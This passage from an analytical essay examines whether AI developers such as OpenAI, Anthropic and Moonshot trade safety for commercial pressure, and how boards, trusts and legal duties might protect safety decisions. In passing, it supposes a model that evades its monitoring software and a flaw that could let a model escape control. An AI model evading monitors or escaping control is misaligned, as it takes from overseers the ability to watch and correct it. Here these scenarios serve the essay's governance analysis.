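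We can't judge from famous cases how often companies put money ahead of safety. Most accounts of them doing so come from critics, because staff tend to leak when they are angry, while companies publicise the sacrifices they make for safety. When a manager quietly decides whether to give testers another month, the decision goes unreported either way.

A decision's closeness to a funding round is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company that raises money three times a year can spend half the year within a month of a round, so about half of its decisions, good or bad, would fall within that window by chance.

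### The firing and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. Four of its six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive on November 16, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman was reinstated less than five days after the firing, and three of those four directors lost their seats.

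A lot of money depended on whether Sam Altman returned to OpenAI after the board fired him. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy shares at a valuation of $86 billion, which would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars. Within hours of the firing, Thrive suspended the purchase and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff to work under him, and more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept. The offer made their threat believable, because they could resign without losing their salaries.

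Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, had written a 52-page memo for the others at their request. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had begun it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Some of the board's complaints concerned safety. In December 2022, Altman had assured directors that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel hadn't approved the most controversial ones. Altman also hadn't told the directors that Microsoft had offered an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review.

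But safety was only part of the dispute, and some of the evidence was second-hand. Sutskever got most of his screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He accused Altman of misleading her about whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed safety approval. Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Sutskever testified that he had never spoken to the lawyer and didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety review.

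Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", but one of them was about money. In a September 2022 document, she complained that the company's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman thought "it didn't matter how we got to this number".

OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the episode. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that Altman would stay and that the firing had resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It published no report, and people involved in the review said nobody had written one.

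Employees had reasons other than money to want Altman back. The board never properly explained the firing to them. Toner testified that the directors had not heard Altman's side or consulted Microsoft, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "amateur city".

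Sutskever then changed sides and signed the employees' letter. According to CTech, he testified that he feared for the company and wasn't worried about his own shares, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026. Fear of rivals also played a part. During the crisis, Murati urged Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and xAI.

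The pending share sale almost certainly strengthened Altman's side, but staff might have revolted over an unexplained firing even without it. It is hard to name a particular safety measure that OpenAI gave up that week. But the directors lost the ability to remove a chief executive they didn't trust, and that matters for safety whatever their motives were.

The trial produced many documents, but the jury never considered whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises in order to enrich themselves, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. Jurors didn't reach that question because they found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

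### Shares as a reason to keep quiet

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The exit papers said that people who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which would make their shares in the private company worth little to them because they couldn't sell them.

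Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as its AI became more powerful, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company after he left. He expected his refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much to be free to criticise a former employer, so the agreements probably kept others quiet, though nobody can know how much criticism they prevented.

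Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested shares. He may have signed them without reading the clause, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare. OpenAI removed the clause and released former employees from their promises, so Kokotajlo kept his shares.

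Protecting the company's reputation, and with it the share price, explains OpenAI's ban on criticism by former staff better than fear of rivals or honest disagreement about risk. Fear of rivals is a good reason to stop former staff from revealing trade secrets, but not from saying that the company is careless. If OpenAI had simply thought its critics were wrong, it could have answered them. However, the ban covered criticism of every kind, so it doesn't show that OpenAI set out to hide dangers. Many employers ask for similar promises in return for severance pay, but OpenAI was unusual in threatening to take away pay that people had already earned.

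On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff go public if these channels failed. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

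The thirteen signers are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and people who sign open letters are unlikely to be typical employees. But six of them withheld their names, including some who still worked at OpenAI, as one would expect if they feared retaliation.

Twelve former OpenAI employees later supported Musk's lawsuit in a court filing. Fortune (2025) reported that one said the plan to become fully for-profit had further convinced him that OpenAI had used its charter as "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public". OpenAI answered that its mission would not change, and pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor.

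### Less time to test

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. An employee said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that testers had worked 20-hour days, and that an analysis after the release found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standard allowed. OpenAI acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

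The date is good evidence of competitive pressure, because waiting a week would have given Google the headlines. Nobody suggested that the world would be in danger if Google held its conference first, so this commercial rivalry doesn't fit a common defense of speed, that a less careful developer might otherwise win the race.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that short safety tests had become normal at OpenAI. The company had spent six months testing GPT-4 but now gave testers just days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a tester who called this "reckless". The *Financial Times* relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Less than two weeks before the report, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round at a $300 billion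 valuation. It was competing with Google, Meta and xAI.

OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is partly plausible, since a program can try thousands of prompts overnight. A small update to a familiar model also needs less testing than GPT-4 did, because GPT-4 was far more capable than anything OpenAI had released before.

However, someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. If a dangerous ability takes 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of discovery each day, testers would have about a 95% chance of finding it in six months and an 11% chance in a week. Automation would have to make the search about 26 times as fast to give them the same chance in a week as in six months. It might do so for problems that testers already know how to look for, but probably not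 for those that they can only find by chance.

OpenAI's allocation of computing power is another possible example. In July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later said it received 1% to 2% of the company's total. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. Members of the team believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic.

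The promise was ambiguous, because OpenAI had said it would provide the computing power over four years. Spread evenly, a fifth of its 2023 total would be 5% of that total each year, and a shrinking share of its current computing power as it bought more chips. So the team's figures might not contradict the wording, although few readers would have taken "20%" to mean 1% or 2%. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

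In Stein's model of short-term pressure, managers first cut what investors can't see, and investors can't see testing time or a research team's share of the chips. But every account of these cuts comes from people who wanted more testing time or more chips, and researchers in most companies think they have too few computers. Records of what the longer tests had found would be better evidence of whether OpenAI cut something valuable or something it could spare.

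### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level. Some frameworks allow the company to relax its precautions if a competitor is less careful. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the company's version of this clause grew broader.

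| Framework | When the company may do less |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | When another developer passes one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
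| Anthropic, February 2026 | By default, it promises stronger future safeguards only if other companies adopt them or it has a clear lead |

OpenAI said that before using its clause to relax a requirement, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the relaxation publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. In the same update, the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

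The argument for such clauses is that holding back achieves little once a similar model is on sale elsewhere. If criminals can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, a careful company loses customers by waiting and protects hardly anyone. But small risks can add up. If ten developers each release a model that independently adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is more than 9%.

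Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are worse than its own, and has a financial reason to conclude that they are. If two companies both wrongly reach that conclusion, they can weaken their safeguards step by step, each believing that the other did so first. The same problem appears in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, where a false belief about a rival is enough to make a team less careful.

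The clauses mention only rivals, but they also protect revenue, so we can't tell from their wording which concern mattered more. A company concerned mainly about careless rivals should be as willing to match their stronger safeguards as their weaker ones. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can match them at a comparable cost.

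### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's old policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that commitment. It also turned some of its own future obligations into recommendations for the whole industry. These included having security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model and, once AI could do much of Anthropic's research, providing a strong argument that this would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

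In the same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion in the funding round led by GIC. A pause could have delayed the products new investors were funding.

Anthropic said that one developer pausing while others carried on "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It argued that the least careful companies would then set the pace and that it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

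Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said another reason for it was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, because the consequences would be so expensive. If he is right, the stricter promise could have made the company less honest about risk.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said, "The system of capital markets says, Go faster." He added that the world, not companies, should decide the pace.

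Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never expected the company to pause, and the old clause about competitors would have let it continue anyway.

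They also valued what Anthropic offered in exchange. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. In each report, it has to explain why it decided to go ahead. But Anthropic still judges most of its own progress, and the new policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

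The funding round is weak evidence that money caused the change. Anthropic announced the round on February 12, while the old promise was still in force, so investors were evidently willing to buy despite it, unless the company had told them it would change. Long-term spending is a more plausible source of pressure, because a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power can't easily stop building the models whose revenue is supposed to pay for it.

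Fear of rivals explains the change at least as well, and Williams and Freund, who don't work for Anthropic, agree that the problem is real. If that fear was the main reason, Anthropic should be willing to slow down when others do. Amodei's later calls for the whole industry to slow down fit this explanation, but they require little of Anthropic until its rivals accept. Williams and Freund also point out that the company's own argument implies it should push harder for regulation than it has.

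Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of July 8, 2026, still lists in its table of contents an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The Pentagon's terms

On the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until February 27 to let the military use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 26, Anthropic refused to give up these limits.

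Within three days, Anthropic weakened one safety commitment and risked a lot of money to keep another. Someone who knew only the date of the funding round could have blamed it for the first decision, but would have had no reason to expect the second.

The contract at stake was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That was about 1% of the revenue Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. But in March, Hegseth carried out a more serious threat by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government had previously used this label mostly for companies linked to foreign adversaries. In April, an appeals court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according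 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Amodei said that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that existing laws and military policies already covered both concerns (Canadian Lawyer, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*). It also argued that the military couldn't rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

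Courts have disagreed about the government's response. A judge in San Francisco blocked the label in March and said the government seemed to be punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, according to the German broadcaster DW. In August, a federal judge in the same city ruled that one of the two legal designations was unlawful. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, on September 25.

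Fear of rivals should have pushed Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, which OpenAI and xAI both accepted. Altman announced OpenAI's deal on the night of the deadline. He had claimed in an internal memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but by then he had been negotiating with the Pentagon for at least two days. The two companies may have honestly disagreed about whether the law gave enough protection, but OpenAI also gained a customer by taking the view that it did.

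Refusing had some commercial benefits. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic, many people deleted the ChatGPT app, and at least one senior OpenAI employee left for Anthropic. Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy depends on attracting staff and customers this way. But he could hardly have expected these benefits to outweigh a government blacklist, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes risk a serious loss over a principle. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would slow development, because rejecting a customer's terms doesn't delay the next model.

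### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that selected organisations could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. It gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months and also bore the cost of the free use it offered those organisations.

This restraint looks more impressive given the policy Anthropic had adopted in February. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on many hacking tests. Anthropic kept its restriction even though it could have argued that holding back therefore achieved little.

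But Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for restricting the release. The restriction brought it a great deal of publicity, and the organisations that received the model could become paying customers. A very large model is also expensive to run, so the company may not have had enough chips to offer it to everyone.

Another possible motive was to stop rivals from copying the model by training their own AI on its answers. This practice, called distillation, is easier to prevent when only a few trusted organisations have access. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's publicly available Fable model.

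Anthropic's next step favours the safety explanation. When it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It would have had less reason to do that if it had been waiting only for more chips. Publicity and safety could both have influenced the April decision, since both gave Anthropic reason to make the same choice.

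### What Moonshot took out of its training data

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

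As planned, Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on November 4. It could no longer withdraw or monitor the model after that. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Removing the material before training is therefore one of the few precautions that outsiders can't simply undo, although they could still train the model on such material themselves.

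Developers use test results to advertise their models, so a lower score could have meant less attention for Moonshot. But most customers don't buy a model for its hacking skills. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on December 3 Moonshot's model still led all open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Moonshot also had a reason to reassure foreign governments and customers, because Kratsios had alleged that the company had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls.

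Leaving the material in would have helped Moonshot compete, so concern about misuse probably played some part in the decision to keep it out. But Moonshot gave up little, because its model stayed ahead of its open rivals. The decision would be stronger evidence of that concern if Moonshot kept the material out even after a rival had used it to build a better open model.

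## Can ownership structures protect safety from money?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and Moonshot weakened its own model, their leaders chose to give something up. Ownership structures are supposed to protect leaders who make such choices, and to let someone else make them if the leaders won't. A company's charter and share classes determine who appoints the directors, who can remove them and whose interests they must consider. Anthropic and OpenAI have used these rules to give people other than ordinary investors some power over businesses worth more than a trillion dollars.

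### The duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. The law doesn't set how much weight each gets, so a board can comply whether it cares a little about safety or a great deal. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, therefore says the form "allows" directors to pursue the public benefit along with profit.

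Delaware law also protects whatever balance the directors choose, as long as their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a founder with $20 billion of stock can vote on whether to release a model.

Only shareholders, not the people a model might harm, can sue to enforce the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company, though if it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's offer price, that was about 24,000 of its 16.9 billion shares, so thousands of investors could probably qualify. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it was worth about $25 billion at its latest valuation, so only its foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could sue.

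Shareholders usually want more profit, so they are more likely to complain about too much caution than too little. The legal form is therefore most useful for defending a board that is already cautious. An ordinary company could usually defend a short delay by arguing that a disaster would ruin the business, so the legal form matters most when caution costs shareholders money they will never get back.

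### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The duty leaves so much to the directors that it matters a lot who picks them. Anthropic has seven directors and five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
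| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In October 2026, four of the seats were held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees also cannot stop a model themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026),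 the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they elect. Those directors may have a financial interest in Anthropic, because the rule against such interests covers the trustees and companies commonly pay directors partly in shares.

The founders' Class F share decides almost everything else that shareholders vote on, including who fills the other three board seats. Issuing more stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Investors who want faster releases can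 complain or sell their shares, but they can't vote the founders out.

It is less clear who can overrule the trust. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of investors dismiss Anthropic's guardians. But in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that October and inferred it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An older certificate, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set one threshold for changing the trust's powers at 85% of the general vote.

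Fried and Reiter wrote in May, before Anthropic created the founders' share. Outside shareholders now hold less than half of the general vote, so they can't form a supermajority without the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The structure therefore protects the trust quite well from outside shareholders, but much less well from people who work at Anthropic and own a lot of its stock.

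### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI had less freedom to design its structure because it began as a charity. To convert its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. They agreed not to, but set several conditions. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

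On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' returns. This goes well beyond the ordinary duty to balance returns against other interests, and it is the strictest rule at either company. However, the directors still have to decide which questions are about safety. They could treat a model that gives dangerous advice as a safety problem or as a fault in the product.

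The Foundation and the business share most of their directors, so the same people would often have to overrule themselves. The attorneys general required at least two Foundation directors to stay off the commercial board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

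The Foundation also owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $325 billion at the latest valuation. A 10% fall in price would cost it more than $30 billion that it could have given to charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trust holds a share that pays nothing, which makes its trustees more independent, though they have fewer powers.

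The conditions could also change. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was making a public listing difficult. OpenAI has since postponed its listing and had trouble filling a funding round, so it may have more reason to ask.

### A delay of three months

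Suppose a new model sometimes evades the software that monitors it, and the board wants three months to fix this. A rival releases an equally capable model the same week. The table shows what each party could do.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who normally decides on a release | Executives | Sam Altman or someone he designates, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Who could impose the delay | A majority of the directors | A majority of the commercial directors, or the Foundation's safety committee |
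| Who could replace those directors | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | The Foundation for all seats |
| Which shareholders could sue | Those with $2 million of shares | Those with 2% of the company |

The board at either company can legally order a delay, but only if it knows about the problem. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required executives to leave such a decision to the board. If executives thought the problem was minor, they might release the model without asking the board.

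One empty seat on Anthropic's board could determine whether the company released the model. In early October, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, after a director resigned in May, so it lacked the majority it was entitled to until it filled the fourth. If its three directors had wanted to delay the model and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie as chief executive, according to loops.

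With all four seats filled, the trust's directors could outvote the founders. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to order the release, because shareholders don't vote on individual products. They could seek the employees' support for overruling the trust, and although that might take longer than the delay, the threat could still make the directors give way, particularly if the share price was falling. A 5% drop from the offer price would cost each founder about $1 billion, and many employees would lose money too.

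At OpenAI, neither Altman nor investors could formally reverse the delay. The Foundation could reverse it by replacing the commercial company's directors, but most of the Foundation's own directors would already have voted on the delay. A shareholder lawsuit would probably fail at either company, because a three-month delay to fix a known fault is easy to justify and OpenAI's directors aren't allowed to weigh the lost revenue.

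If instead the board wanted to release the model and someone else wanted to stop it, OpenAI would have the stronger safeguard. Its safety committee could halt the release immediately. Anthropic's trustees would first have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the model might already be on sale by then. The attorneys general could also sue OpenAI for breaking the conditions it agreed to with them, whereas Anthropic has no such agreement.

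### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter call people like Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's nonprofit directors "self-appointed mission guardians". These guardians choose their own successors and can sacrifice investors' profits for a public goal. Critics usually worry that they will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter think the guardians may also do too much, since nobody can easily dismiss them and no bonus can reward them for something as vague as benefiting humanity. In the worst case, guardians hurt both investors and their own mission.

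The study's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors chose their own colleagues and successors. They were responsible for the company's social mission and protecting the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The arrangement lasted two decades without open conflict. The board says it even stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

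In July 2021, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, because it didn't want the ice cream sold in the occupied territories. Several US states sold Unilever securities in response. According to Gioino, Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, so the directors failed to stop the sales there. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

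Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's board crisis of 2023. The directors put investors' money at risk by dismissing Altman, but he returned to his post, and many safety-minded researchers later left. Fried argues that Anthropic avoids some of this danger with its kill switch, which lets investors dismiss the company's guardians, because guardians who know this will back down before they go too far. The study acknowledges that this also makes them less able to protect the public.

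Two failures are very little evidence, and the authors don't claim that guardians always fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever's shares also fell for other reasons. Within six months of the announcement, for example, investors were reacting badly to Unilever's £50 billion bid for a consumer health business.

The OpenAI case fits the theory only if the directors acted to protect safety, and safety was just part of the dispute. Directors of any company might fire a chief executive they believed had lied to them.

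A more serious objection is that the guardians in both cases may have been too weak, which would suggest that guardians need more power, including the money to survive a fight. Unilever could overrule the Ben & Jerry's directors because it owned the company and controlled its operations. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the unchecked power of a parent company with different motives. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make investors or staff accept it.

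OpenAI's guardians also probably did not leave safety worse off than if they had never existed. Without them, Altman would have run the company throughout. The departures were a loss, but the attorneys general could impose their 2025 conditions only because OpenAI had once been a nonprofit.

The study's argument about competition is more persuasive. If a company with guardians gives up a sale, a rival without them can make it instead. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks rest on the same reasoning. The argument is less convincing when the company's own model adds a new danger, such as a flaw that could let the model escape control, because a rival's release doesn't remove that danger.

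### Founders and parent companies in charge

Most of the other large developers have no mission guardians. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, through shares with extra votes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold most of its votes through similar shares.

A founder who controls a company can ignore impatient shareholders. If Zuckerberg decided to hold back a dangerous model for a year, no shareholder vote could force him to release it. Stein's model of managerial myopia also predicts less short-term pressure on founders who seldom sell shares. But nobody could force Zuckerberg to delay a model either, so the decision depends on what he believes, and he has described fear of an AI takeover as closer to hysteria. Musk thinks AI could end humanity, but his pay awards at SpaceX depend on the company reaching very high market values.

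Investors don't seem to object much to founder control. Lichtenberg cites data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves companies, since founders can demand it most easily when investors are already eager to buy. But a company probably doesn't have to give shareholders control to raise money.

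When a conventional company owns an AI laboratory, the laboratory's leaders may not make the final decisions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks that year. Google's advertising profits reduce the pressure to satisfy new investors. However, DeepMind has no separate trust or foundation that could stop Alphabet's leaders from releasing a model to protect the search business.

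### Changing what executives gain

Another approach is to leave control of the company unchanged but tie executives' pay to safety. In 2024, Microsoft began basing part of its top executives' pay on cybersecurity. How well such bonuses work depends on how well the company measures safety.

The drilling company Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, where an explosion killed 11 people in 2010. Transocean still called that year its best ever for safety. It paid its executives safety bonuses for the year because its bonus formula relied on company-wide accident statistics. After a public outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

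An AI developer could make the same mistake by rewarding executives when their models give fewer harmful answers. Those answers are easy to count, but the count may reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Cutting bonuses whenever staff reported a danger would be worse, because managers would then want fewer reports. It would make more sense to pay executives for completing planned tests and fixing the faults those tests find, though someone independent would still have to judge the results. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that independent directors set executives' pay.

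The evidence is better for making executives wait before they sell shares. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* that companies' investment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares were due to vest. Flammer and Bansal (2017) compared companies where shareholder proposals for long-term pay narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. The companies that passed them later performed better and invested more in innovation. Neither study is about safety, but both suggest that executives respond to when they can sell.

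Making executives wait a long time to sell their shares would discourage them from boasting just before a sale or hiding a fault that might come out next year. It would do much less to discourage them from risking a catastrophe, because shares can't fall below zero. If a model does damage that costs far more than the company is worth, even an executive who never sells bears only a tiny part of that cost.

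Giving wealth away, by contrast, reduces an executive's financial interest in the share price. If each Anthropic founder gave away 80% of their stock, as they have pledged, each would keep about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion at the offer price. A 1% change in the price would then affect each founder's wealth by $40 million instead of $200 million, so they would still have a financial reason to care about the price, but a much smaller one. Lichtenberg points out that the Class F share would let founders keep their say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. They could therefore give up most of the money without giving investors control of the company.

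The founders' pledge to give away their shares changes little until they do so, and a charity that keeps the shares has the same interest in their price as the founders had. Anthropic put about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. To remove its interest in the share price, a charity would have to sell its Anthropic shares and buy something else. But a rule against short-term pressure would make executives hold their shares for longer, so a company can't get the full benefit of both measures from the same shares.

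### How much of this has been tested

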